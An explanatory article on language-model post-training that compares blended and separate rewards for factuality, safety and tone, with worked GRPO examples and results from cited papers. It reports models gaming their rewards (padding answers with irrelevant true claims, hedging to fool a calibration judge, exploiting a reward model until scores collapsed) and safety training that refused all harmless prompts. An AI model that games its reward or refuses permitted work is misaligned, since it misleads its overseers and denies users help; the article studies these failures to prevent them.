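# Training a language model on separate objectives or on one blended reward

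## What post-training optimises and where objectives can be kept apart

Post-training is the stage of a language model's training that follows pretraining and shapes how the model behaves towards its users. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over trillions of tokens of text. Post-training turns that predictor into an assistant, which developers want to state true things, avoid causing harm and be pleasant to talk to, all at once. Each of these properties is an objective. Developers can score responses on every objective, combine the scores into one number, called a blended reward, and train on it. They can also keep the objectives apart for some or all of the process. The choice matters because the objectives sometimes conflict, and the model still has to give the user a single answer.

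### From example answers to reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example of what pretraining alone produces. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gives only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

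Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People or stronger models write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains on them with the same next-token prediction as in pretraining, except that only the answer's tokens count towards the loss. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes every post-training method by the weight it puts on each token's gradient, the direction in which the model's parameters must move to make that token more likely. In SFT the weight is 1 for every answer token, and nothing in the data marks an answer as one to avoid.

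Reinforcement learning replaces that constant weight with one that depends on how good a response is, so it needs a score. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) paid labellers to rank four to nine responses to the same prompt for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. They then trained a reward model, a language model altered to output a single number, on the pairs in each ranking. The loss for one pair is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function. The difference between two scores therefore determines the predicted probability that a labeller would prefer one response to the other, and a two-point lead corresponds to about 88%. The labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so even a reward model that closely matches their rankings reflects a good deal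 of disagreement.

Instead of relying on human rankings, a developer can prompt a general-purpose model with written criteria and use it as a judge. In mathematics and programming, a short program can often score responses by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. With any of these judges, the model generates its own responses, the judge scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the score for drifting away from the SFT model, because a model trained too hard against an imperfect judge produces responses that score well but serve people badly.

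### Factuality, safety and tone

Factuality is whether a response's claims about the world are true. Ouyang and colleagues called this truthfulness and measured it instead of honesty. Measuring honesty would have required comparing the model's output with its beliefs, which they had no way to determine.

A response is safe if it harms neither the user nor anyone else. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open models, distinguishes safety from helpfulness with the example of detailed bomb-making instructions, which would satisfy the person asking but are unsafe. Harm is hard to label because it often depends on what people do with the response. The InstructGPT labellers at first marked whether outputs were "potentially harmful", but the researchers dropped this question because it required too much speculation about later use. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether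 a response contains violent content or denigrates a protected class.

Tone covers how warm or blunt a response is, how long it is, and how heavily it is formatted. Lambert gives two example replies to a person panicking about a presentation the next day. One tells the person to stop overthinking it, while the other first acknowledges that the situation sounds stressful. Both give much the same advice, to rehearse and then rest, so tone can vary a good deal with little change in content.

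The three objectives, then, are compatible on many prompts, but they conflict when the comforting thing to say is false. Suppose a user has stopped taking antibiotics for a kidney infection because they believe garlic will cure it. The user is frightened, says they couldn't bear another visit to the doctor, and asks only to be told that this is the right decision. Garlic does not cure kidney infections, and an untreated one can spread to the blood. A model trained mainly for warmth might agree with the user, while one trained mainly for caution might express sympathy but decline to discuss medicine, leaving the false belief uncorrected.

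Most developers would want neither. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) lists target behaviours for an assistant, including being diplomatically honest about uncomfortable truths even when the user is emotionally invested, and giving medical information with suitable caveats instead of only referring the user to a clinician. A response can do both if it gives up some reassurance. The difficulty in training is making that response score higher than the alternatives.

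### How a score becomes an update

Much recent work uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), judges whether a response did better than expected with the help of a value model, a second network typically about as large as the one in training. GRPO saves that expense. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses the group's average reward as the expectation. The advantage of response i, with reward rᵢ, is

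Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The advantage replaces the constant 1 in SFT, if we ignore some safeguards on the size of each step. A positive advantage makes every token of the response more likely, and a negative one makes them all less likely.

Suppose three judges each score four responses to the user with the kidney infection from 0 to 1, and each response's blended reward is the unweighted sum of its three scores.

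| Response | Factuality | Safety | Tone | Sum | Advantage from the sum | Advantage from tone alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm agreement that garlic is working | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.4 | +1.4 |
| Blunt correction, with an order to see a doctor today | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 1.8 | +0.2 | −1.4 |
| Sympathetic refusal to discuss the treatment | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Correction that acknowledges the fear and urges care today | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.4 | +1.4 | +0.3 |

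The sums average 1.7 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the gentle correction has an advantage of (2.4 − 1.7) / 0.5 = 1.4. Training on the blended reward makes the gentle correction more likely and the warm falsehood less likely. Training on tone alone would make the falsehood more likely, because it has the highest tone score of the four responses. The blunt correction has the worst tone in the group, but its accuracy and safety scores outweigh that, so the blended reward makes the whole response slightly more likely, including its cold tone.

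Advantages are relative, so an objective with its own reward affects training only when responses to the same prompt score differently on it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that when most responses in a group receive the same score, the advantages shrink towards zero and the group contributes almost nothing to the update, however many of its responses were wrong. If all four responses had been equally warm and equally false, the model would have learned nothing from the prompt.

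### Four places to keep objectives apart

Objectives can be separated as early as the preference data and the reward models. *Llama 2* describes two sets of human comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety, with different annotator guidelines and a separate reward model for each objective. The paper's explanation is that helpfulness and safety sometimes trade off, which makes it hard for a single reward model to do well on both. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the helpfulness model agreed with the human choice 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On the safety test set, the gap was smaller, with the safety model at 64.5% and the helpfulness model at 62.8%. Specialisation therefore made a much larger difference on the helpfulness set, but because both models were specialised, the comparison doesn't directly measure how well a single model trained for both objectives would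 have done.

A developer with separate scores must still decide when to combine them. Developers usually add the scores and compute the advantage from the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead computes an advantage for each reward and then adds the advantages, so each response still ends up with a single number. In the paper's example, there are two responses and two rewards, each either 0 or 1, and one response earns neither reward. Under GRPO, the other response gets an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. (The paper's standard deviation divides by one less than the number of responses; with the convention in the table above, the advantage would be 1.) Under GDPO, it gets 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for both.

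Developers can also keep objectives apart by training on them in sequence, one objective or group of objectives at a time, so that no single update has to serve them all. Later training can undo earlier training, however, so developers have to choose the order of the stages carefully. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes a recipe that puts the stage on injection attacks (instructions hidden in the text that a model processes) last, so that the stages for general capability cannot erode what the model has learned about these attacks.

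The most thorough separation is in the weights, the model's learned parameters. Developers train several copies of a model into different specialists, then merge them. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained specialists with SFT followed by GRPO. It then merged them through on-policy distillation, which replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage of its previous model. In on-policy distillation, a student model generates its own responses and learns to match a specialist's token probabilities on them. Most specialists so far divide the work by skill rather than by objectives such as factuality, safety and tone. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), for example, mentions specialists in mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. The survey also notes that the merging step must determine which specialist is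 relevant, how much weight it gets and what happens when specialists' behaviours conflict. Separate training therefore postpones the conflict over the garlic prompt, because the student must still answer it with one set of weights.

### Where the blended reward sits

A single blended reward, in its purest form, combines all the objectives in one judge, one score, one training run and one model. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning comes close. Its reward model output one number for how much labellers would like a response, so the labellers had to weigh the objectives themselves, following written instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told them to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because these were what the researchers really cared about. A preference score like this has a ranking of the objectives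 built into it, so a developer who later wants a different ranking needs new comparisons. With separate judges, the developer can change a weight in a formula instead.

Most systems fall between the extremes and can separate objectives at one level while blending them at another. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes an earlier DeepSeek model, is an example. DeepSeek trained a helpfulness judge on 66,000 pairs of responses and a safety judge on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness judge scored only the final summary, while the safety judge also scored the reasoning before it. The recipe also separated objectives in time, with a first reinforcement learning stage centred on reasoning and a second that added general behaviour. The second stage used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because longer training on them risked reward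 hacking, in which a model pursues a high score by means the developers did not intend.

The reward in that second stage is the sum of a reasoning term, a general term and a term for keeping to one language. DeepSeek assigned each general prompt to either the helpfulness data or the safety data and used the matching judge, so the sum never weighed helpfulness against safety within a single response. The garlic prompt, for example, would have gone to one judge or the other. The two objectives were blended only across the batch of prompts, because both updated the same weights in the same run.

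An expert model trained separately from others can still have a blended reward. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two separately trained experts, one for agentic work such as software engineering and web search, and one for alignment. The developers then merge them by on-policy distillation. The agentic expert's reward combines correctness with a penalty for length. A judge also examines solutions that pass their tests. If it flags one as cheating, the correctness score becomes zero, but the length penalty still applies.

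### From one preference score to many specialists

Post-training recipes have largely moved towards separating objectives since 2022. InstructGPT had three steps and one reward model. In 2023, *Llama 2* split the reward model in two, used a rule to choose which score counted for each response, and trained five successive versions of the chat model. Tülu 3, in late 2024, used SFT, then preference training, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* made large-scale reinforcement learning the centre of a multi-stage recipe. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes the recipes that followed. DeepSeek-V3.2, in December 2025, was made by training six specialists, distilling them into one model through SFT and finishing with a single mixed GRPO run. A month later, Xiaomi merged about six specialists into MiMo-V2-Flash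 by on-policy distillation instead. By the end of 2026, Kimi K3 had nine such specialists, according to Lambert, and DeepSeek-V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten each.

Lambert and Timbers attribute the change partly to conflict between abilities, because reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and agent tasks in one run eventually improves one ability at the expense of another. Their other reasons have less to do with how models learn. On-policy distillation had matured, and training specialists lets teams in large organisations work in parallel. The popularity of specialist recipes is therefore weak evidence that blending fails, and developers have not converged on them. GLM-5 goes through three stages of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, agent tasks and general behaviour, before distillation. For MAI-Thinking-1, from June 2026, Microsoft trained three specialists,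 combined them through SFT on their outputs and finished with another round of reinforcement learning on the combined model.

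## How factuality, safety and tone are turned into training signals

Each objective needs a score, whether the developer blends objectives or keeps them separate. Any score is open to reward hacking because it only approximates the property it is meant to measure. If very short answers, irrelevant facts or refusals score well, the model produces more of them. Developers therefore usually add a counterweight to a measure of factuality, safety or tone, such as a second term in the reward, a second type of prompt or a limit on how far the model can drift from its starting point. As a result, even the reward for a single objective is often a small blend.

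### Counting true claims

A long response about a historical figure may contain dozens of claims, and unlike the solution to a mathematics problem, it cannot be compared with a single correct answer. Researchers therefore split the response into separate claims and check each one. VeriScore uses a language model to extract the verifiable claims, searches Google for evidence, and has a model judge whether the evidence supports each claim. The response's factual precision is the share of these claims that the evidence supports.

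Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) turned VeriScore into a reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, first circulated in August 2025. The original tool takes about two minutes per response, so they ran its steps in parallel to cut that to under five seconds. Precision alone gives a response with one correct claim the same perfect score as a response with fifty, although the first is much easier to produce. Early experiments showed another weakness. When asked who Leon Wildes is, the model answered that he is an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

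Their reward has three terms:

R = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · J

Here F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The first term is therefore precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second term rewards detail. J is 1 if a judge prefers the response to one from the original model and 0 otherwise, and this term is meant to keep answers relevant. The constants λ and μ set the weights of detail and relevance. A response in the wrong format gets −1 whatever it contains.

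The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, with several versions of this reward. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o, which was not used in the training reward, chose the trained model's response over the original model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
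| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Training on precision alone raised precision by almost 25 points. The number of supported claims also rose, although the argument about single-claim responses implies that answers would lose detail. The 1 added to the denominator may have helped, because one correct claim out of one scores 0.5, while ten out of ten score 0.91. The win rate still fell to 43.5%, which suggests that some of the added facts had little to do with the question.

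Adding the detail term produced the model with the highest precision in the table but the lowest win rate, so a developer who checked only the factuality scores would have picked it. The researchers found that its responses contained general statements that were true but irrelevant. Such statements are easy to get right, so including them raises both precision and detail.

Replacing detail with relevance in the reward raised the win rate to 54.4%, with precision only 1.6 points lower than under the precision-only reward. At μ = 0.1, winning the judge's comparison adds as much to the reward as ten points of precision, so an off-topic answer has to be far more precise to get the same reward.

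With all three terms and a small weight on detail, the model made 13% more supported claims than without the detail term, while precision fell by one point and the win rate stayed just above half. Increasing the detail weight tenfold lowered the win rate to 45.7%. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the number of supported claims adds about 0.07 to the reward at the higher weight, compared with 0.007 at the lower one. The relevance term was no longer large enough to offset the reward gained by padding.

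Limiting length does not replace the relevance term. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also trained a model on fixed pairs of responses. The two responses in each pair differed widely in precision but were within 10% of each other in length. Precision reached 67.8%, about the same as with the precision and relevance reward, but the win rate was only 37.8%. The study had no human raters, and a version of VeriScore measured precision for both the reward and the final evaluation, so some of the gain could reflect the tool's quirks.

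In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off with different judges. They sampled eight answers to each question from a base model, checked the claims against Wikipedia and compiled the supported ones into a checklist. One part of their reward measures how much of the checklist a response covers and how accurately. Another part comes from a small reward model that estimates, without searching for evidence, whether each claim is true.

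Training Qwen2.5-14B with truthfulness as the only factual reward raised precision on one benchmark from 43.5% to 72.4%, but lowered recall, the share of relevant facts that the answer includes, from 66.1% to 36.9%. With the checklist alone, recall rose slightly to 67.8% and precision fell slightly to 42.4%. Splitting the factual weight equally between the two gave 55.2% precision and 68.1% recall. On a harder benchmark, the truthfulness-only model won 15.3% of comparisons with the base model, while the mixed version won 65.5%. All three versions also included a general preference reward with a weight of 0.1, which was evidently too small to keep the truthfulness-only model useful.

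### One pass or fail for the whole response

A developer can make the score all-or-nothing instead of adding terms to it. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) propose a binary retrieval-augmented reward, in which a verifier model checks the whole response against passages from relevant web pages. The reward is 1 if the verifier finds no contradictions and 0 otherwise. Adding irrelevant facts cannot raise the score above 1, and each extra claim risks a contradiction that would reduce it to 0. Because the verifier does not split the response into claims, scoring is two to four times as fast as with VeriScore.

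The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, which had already been fully post-trained, on real user prompts. In the table below, the long-answer figure is the percentage of claims that are wrong, and the short-answer figure is the percentage of questions the model answers wrongly. AlpacaEval uses a judge to assess open-ended responses, and higher scores are better.

| Reward | Errors in long answers | Errors in short answers | AlpacaEval |
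|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| General quality judge | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| Continuous VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| Binary | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

The binary reward cut hallucination (false statements presented as fact) in long answers by 39.3%, and the continuous VeriScore reward cut it by about 34%. The two differed much more in their effect on AlpacaEval scores, which fell by 12.5 points with the continuous reward and by less than one point with the binary reward. The continuous reward seems to have led the model to replace informative details with safe, high-level statements.

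This comparison is somewhat unfair to continuous rewards because the VeriScore reward, as described, measures only how well evidence supports the claims, without the relevance term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had found necessary. Other variants give better evidence about the binary design. Turning VeriScore into a pass or fail at a threshold of 0.5 still harmed general quality. Having the whole-response verifier give a rating from 0 to 10 also harmed it, because the model learned which styles the verifier favoured. The benefit therefore seems to come from combining a whole-response check with a strict pass or fail.

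A model can exploit the binary reward by saying very little. When Chen, Asai and colleagues trained with a weak penalty for drifting from the original model, they got brief, uninformative answers that rarely contradicted anything. Tripling the penalty restored the detail. In the main run with Qwen3-8B, the number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all of the reduction was in false claims. As a safeguard separate from the reward, the researchers also stopped training early if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any benchmark of general ability.

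### Paying for "I don't know"

Answering "I don't know" does not contradict any web page, so the binary reward scores it the same as a correct answer. After training, Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Only the drift penalty encourages the model to attempt questions, by preserving the original model's habit of answering.

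Reflection AI, the company that developed Beam, put this counterweight into the reward. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, a judge compares each answer with a reference and gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Suppose that the model's answer to a question would be right with probability p. The expected reward for answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

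while abstaining always earns 0.5. Answering therefore pays only if p is greater than 0.5.

This works even if the model never calculates p. Suppose it gives eight responses to one question, of which two are correct, four are wrong and two are abstentions. The six attempts get an average reward of 0.33 and the abstentions get 0.5, so on balance the update makes abstaining more likely. If five of the six attempts had been correct, they would have averaged 0.83, and the update would have favoured answering.

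Other reward values change the threshold. If the reward is c for a correct answer, a for an abstention and w for a wrong answer, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when p > (a − w) / (c − w). A reward for accuracy alone gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so the threshold is zero and any guess with some chance of being correct is better than abstaining. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives 2 for a correct answer, 1 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Without the other terms in its reward, the threshold is two-thirds. With the binary retrieval-augmented reward, the threshold is 1, so answering can never do better than abstaining.

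Training may not produce the behaviour that the threshold favours. On 300 questions from SimpleQA, a difficult factual benchmark, wrong answers from one of the models that Ren and colleagues trained fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, and refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. The share of correct answers stayed at about 1.7%. A model with so few correct answers should abstain almost every time under this reward, but this one still answered more than half of the questions wrongly.

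One reason for such a gap is that reinforcement learning cannot strengthen a response the model never samples. Beam rarely abstained at first, so Reflection AI began with supervised examples, about two-thirds of them abstentions and one-third correct answers. These came from an earlier Beam checkpoint because the examples had to match what Beam knew. For the reinforcement learning stage, the company sampled 16 responses to each candidate question and dropped questions whose responses all earned the same reward. The remaining questions made up about 3% of the training mixture.

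Beam's earlier calibration reward had five levels. From best to worst, they were a confident correct answer, a hedged correct answer, an abstention, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The judge had to infer confidence from the wording, and the model learned to exploit that. Under this ranking, adding a hedge to a wrong answer raises its score without any improvement in the model's knowledge. The three-level reward counts a hedged answer as an abstention, and the judge also penalises responses that list several answers or none. Reflection AI chose not to treat hedged answers as wrong, partly because other tasks require a best guess with a caveat, and it didn't want the model to refuse those.

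During training, Beam learned when to withhold an answer but did not learn new facts. Confident errors fell, while accuracy on questions it could already answer stayed roughly stable. The reward also made abstention more consistent across reasoning settings. Before reinforcement learning, 41% of the test questions that Beam declined at its lowest reasoning setting were answered incorrectly at its highest, where it reasons for longer. Afterwards, the figure was 12%.

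All of Beam's calibration scores depend on the final answer, which leaves the reasoning before it unchecked. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) found that reasoning models hallucinated more than their ordinary counterparts on three benchmarks. They examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, did not, and traced most of the errors to faulty reasoning steps. These models differ in more than their rewards, so the comparison cannot prove that rewarding only final answers caused the additional hallucinations.

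Li and Ng propose scoring each sentence of the reasoning as 1 if the evidence supports it, 0 if the evidence is neutral and −1 if the evidence contradicts it. They add the average to the reward for the final answer. Their algorithm also reverses the advantage of a contradicted sentence inside a successful response, so that training makes the sentence less likely.

### Penalising refusals as well as harm

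A safety score is even easier to exploit than a factuality score, because a model that refuses every request never gives harmful help. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) report that after their first run with human safety labels at OpenAI, the model refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation and had a perfect safety score.

Safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data. In them, annotators had rated refusals of harmful requests highly, but only a third of the harmless prompts came with an example of a bad refusal. The reward model therefore gave refusals of harmless prompts almost the same score as helpful answers. The researchers then added a poor refusal to every harmless prompt. In a human evaluation, the next model still refused about 15% of harmless requests.

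Rule Based Rewards were OpenAI's alternative to relying on such labels. A grader model answers yes-or-no propositions about a response, such as whether it contains a short apology, refuses the request or criticises the user. The total reward is

R = R(helpfulness) + Σ wᵢφᵢ,

where R(helpfulness) comes from an ordinary reward model, φᵢ is mostly the grader's probability that proposition i is true, and wᵢ is its weight. The desired answers depend on the request. A brief, non-judgmental refusal is ideal for a request for criminal advice but unacceptable for a request to summarise a news story about crime. The researchers fitted the weights so that the total reward ranked example responses in the order that their written policy required. They needed only 518 human-labelled responses, which they used to refine the grader's instructions.

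In the human evaluation, the model trained on corrected human labels avoided disallowed content every time and complied with 84.7% of harmless requests. The model trained with Rule Based Rewards avoided disallowed content 97.3% of the time and complied with 97.0% of harmless requests, so it was slightly less safe but refused far fewer harmless requests. Models trained with weaker graders refused more harmless requests. The smallest grader judged 43.8% of propositions correctly and the largest 93.6%.

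Over-refusal is still a common result of safety training, according to Kim and Kumar (2026) in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*. They mix harmless prompts into their training to keep the model from refusing everything.

Beam's safety judge follows the same principle with a much simpler rule. It classifies a response as an answer, a refusal or a pivot (steering away from the request), then applies this table.

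| Request | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Answered | Refused or pivoted |
| Harmful | Refused or pivoted | Answered |

The judge also receives the context it needs to recognise harm. For a long conversation, this includes the earlier turns. For a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards), it includes the underlying request, which the attacker may have encoded or hidden among innocent questions. When the model is using tools, the context specifies which action would be unsafe.

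The rule treats harmful compliance and over-refusal equally, but the safety data has five harmful prompts for every harmless one, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. A model that refused everything would therefore pass five prompts out of six. Harmless prompts, though outnumbered, can still push the model back towards answering if some responses in a group answer and others refuse.

Beam's results are in the direction one would expect from this ratio. During reinforcement learning, its rate of refusing or pivoting on harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, while its rate of answering harmless ones fell by 10.5%. The later merging stage recovered much of that loss. The ratio is a plausible cause, since Mu and colleagues found a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal when they varied the balance of harmful and harmless prompts. Their main experiments used equal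 numbers of prompts to refuse and to answer. Reflection AI also gave safety tasks a fixed weight of only 5% in the alignment expert's training mixture, so the other 95% had plenty of influence on how readily the model helped.

A judge of this kind measures only whether the model helped, so it cannot replace a factuality reward. For example, a user might want to hear that garlic will cure a kidney infection. If the judge classified the request as harmless, warm agreement would count as an answer and pass, while a sympathetic refusal would fail. The rule also gives the same credit to a curt refusal as to a considerate one when a request is harmful, whereas OpenAI's propositions also covered the style of refusals.

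### Learning tone from comparisons

Tone is harder to reduce to propositions. A developer can check a reply for an apology or an insult, but how warm it should be depends on the person and the situation, and there is no reference answer to compare it with. Mu and colleagues expected explicit rules to be harder to apply to subjective tasks such as writing a good essay. Developers therefore ask people which response they prefer, or use a judge calibrated to people's choices.

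For Beam, annotators rated responses on nine attributes, including correctness, safety, coverage, focus, clarity and tone, and also compared each response with one from another model. For tone, they judged whether the response suited its context without being robotic, preachy, sycophantic or condescending. Five people labelled each pair, and Reflection AI averaged the labels from the three who agreed most closely.

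The nine ratings largely moved together, and a single underlying quality factor had a correlation of 0.95 with overall preference. This makes it reasonable to train on one preference score, but that score does not isolate tone, because a response may win by being warmer, more complete or better organised.

The importance of each attribute also changed during development. Coverage mattered most when annotators judged early, weaker checkpoints, and focus became more important as the model improved. A judge calibrated only once would have kept applying the old priorities, so the company collected new labels on 200 to 300 prompts every two weeks.

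People cannot score every response in a reinforcement learning run, so a generative reward model, a language model that writes its judgement as text, scores them instead. It compares Beam's answer with a fixed response to the same prompt, called an anchor, and chooses one of five levels from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured. These levels are converted to a reward between 0 and 1. Language models can favour whichever response they read first, so the order stays the same for all of a prompt's comparisons. Any advantage from the order then applies equally to the whole group and cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average reward.

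Reflection AI tried scoring each response on its own, but the scores in a group covered only about a quarter of the available range. It also tried using the judge's numerical strength of preference, but this gave nearly the maximum reward for trivial improvements. If the anchors were too weak, Beam's responses beat them from the start and the model had little left to learn. The company also checked the anchors for factual errors and outdated claims, and dropped the 2.6% of prompts without an accurate, current anchor.

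The preference judge still gave higher scores to longer responses, so the reward subtracts a penalty proportional to the length of the final answer. One further grader flags unnecessary content, such as needless follow-up questions and self-praise. Another flags missing content, as when the model refuses without good reason or asks for clarification when it could have answered. Each grader's result multiplies the preference score, so even a high-scoring response loses part of its reward if it is flagged. The size of each grader's penalty depends on how often human labels confirmed its flags.

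These additions followed failures in earlier versions of the recipe. In the first version, Beam's score on held-out prompts peaked early and then collapsed as the model exploited its reward model. Stronger judges and anchors prevented the collapse in the second version, but progress soon levelled off. After the company fixed further exploits, scores in the final version rose throughout training. Each version changed several things at once, so the results do not show how much any one fix contributed.

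The *Beam Model Technical Report* also gives a method for predicting which habits a reward will strengthen. Let π be the share of responses that show a habit, such as unnecessary formatting, and let L be its log-odds, log(π / (1 − π)). Let g be how far those responses score above the others in their group, in standard deviations. Then the change during training is approximately

dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π),

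where κη is a constant for the speed of learning, which the company estimated from one completed run. A habit grows if g is positive and shrinks if g is negative. If π is zero, nothing changes, which is why Beam needed examples of abstention before it could learn to abstain through reinforcement learning.

Before training begins, developers can measure π and g from a few dozen groups of responses and change the reward if a bad habit has a positive g. Reflection AI used such predictions to reduce formulaic structure and unnecessary formatting. A related equation predicted how much each part of the reward would improve. Across 318 runs, its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains.

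The method works only for habits that someone has thought to measure. To catch the rest, Reflection AI had people judge the latest checkpoints, which it regarded as the only reliable way to detect the model drifting from what people want. These judgments also provided a check on the automated comparisons used for evaluation. The automated judge predicted that Beam would beat GLM-5.2, another open model, in 56.5% of comparisons, and human raters preferred Beam in 56.3%.

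## Combining several scores into one reward

A developer with separate scores for factuality, safety and tone still needs a formula to combine them into one number. The table below applies four common formulas to the earlier illustrative scores for the four replies to the user treating a kidney infection with garlic. The gate gives zero if factuality or safety is below 0.5, and the sum of the scores otherwise. The all-or-nothing reward is 1 if all three scores are at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

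| Response | Sum | Gate | Product | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm agreement that garlic is working | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blunt correction, with an order to see a doctor today | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Sympathetic refusal to discuss the treatment | 1.6 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Correction that acknowledges the fear and urges care today | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.49 | 1 |

The gentle correction ranks first under every formula, but the order of the others changes. Under the product, the blunt correction's tone score of zero makes its reward zero despite its accuracy, so it gets no more than the falsehood and less than the refusal. The all-or-nothing formula gives the same reward to three very different failures.

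### Weighted sums

The usual starting point is a weighted sum,

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ,

where each r is the score on one objective and each w is its weight. The weights are exchange rates, so a high enough score on one objective can make up for a low score on another. In the garlic example, doubling the weight of tone would raise the warm falsehood to 2.0, above the blunt correction at 1.8.

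Adding a term can also change the effect of an existing one. Under Beam's calibration reward, abstaining earns 0.5, so answering has a higher expected reward only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Suppose a tone judge adds 0.2 to every attempted answer and nothing to an abstention. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward for attempting it rises from p to p + 0.2, which exceeds 0.5 when p > 0.3. The model now gets more reward on average by guessing, even on questions it would get wrong almost 70% of the time, although the factuality score is unchanged. Giving abstentions the same bonus would restore the 50% threshold.

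*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures a similar problem on medical questions. A judge checks each response against a list of weighted criteria, and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets. Training Qwen3-4B this way raised its score on such lists from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. Given a prompt that mentioned only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the response should not bury its advice to seek care in a long text.

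The researchers could detect the incentive in the reward without training a model. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. A model can therefore earn reward by meeting several easy criteria instead of one hard one. The trained model's answers were four times as long as the untrained model's, but length does not explain the result, because cutting them by 42% did not change their score on the physicians' criteria.

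### Thresholds and gates

A gate stops this kind of compensation by making one score decide whether another counts. Meta used one for *Llama 2*, which had separate reward models for safety and helpfulness:

- If the prompt carries a tag for prompts that might elicit unsafe responses, or if the safety score is below 0.15, the reward is the safety score.
- Otherwise, the reward is the helpfulness score.

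Meta then converted the result to log-odds and standardised it, which made training more stable and kept the reward in proportion to the penalty for drifting from the original model.

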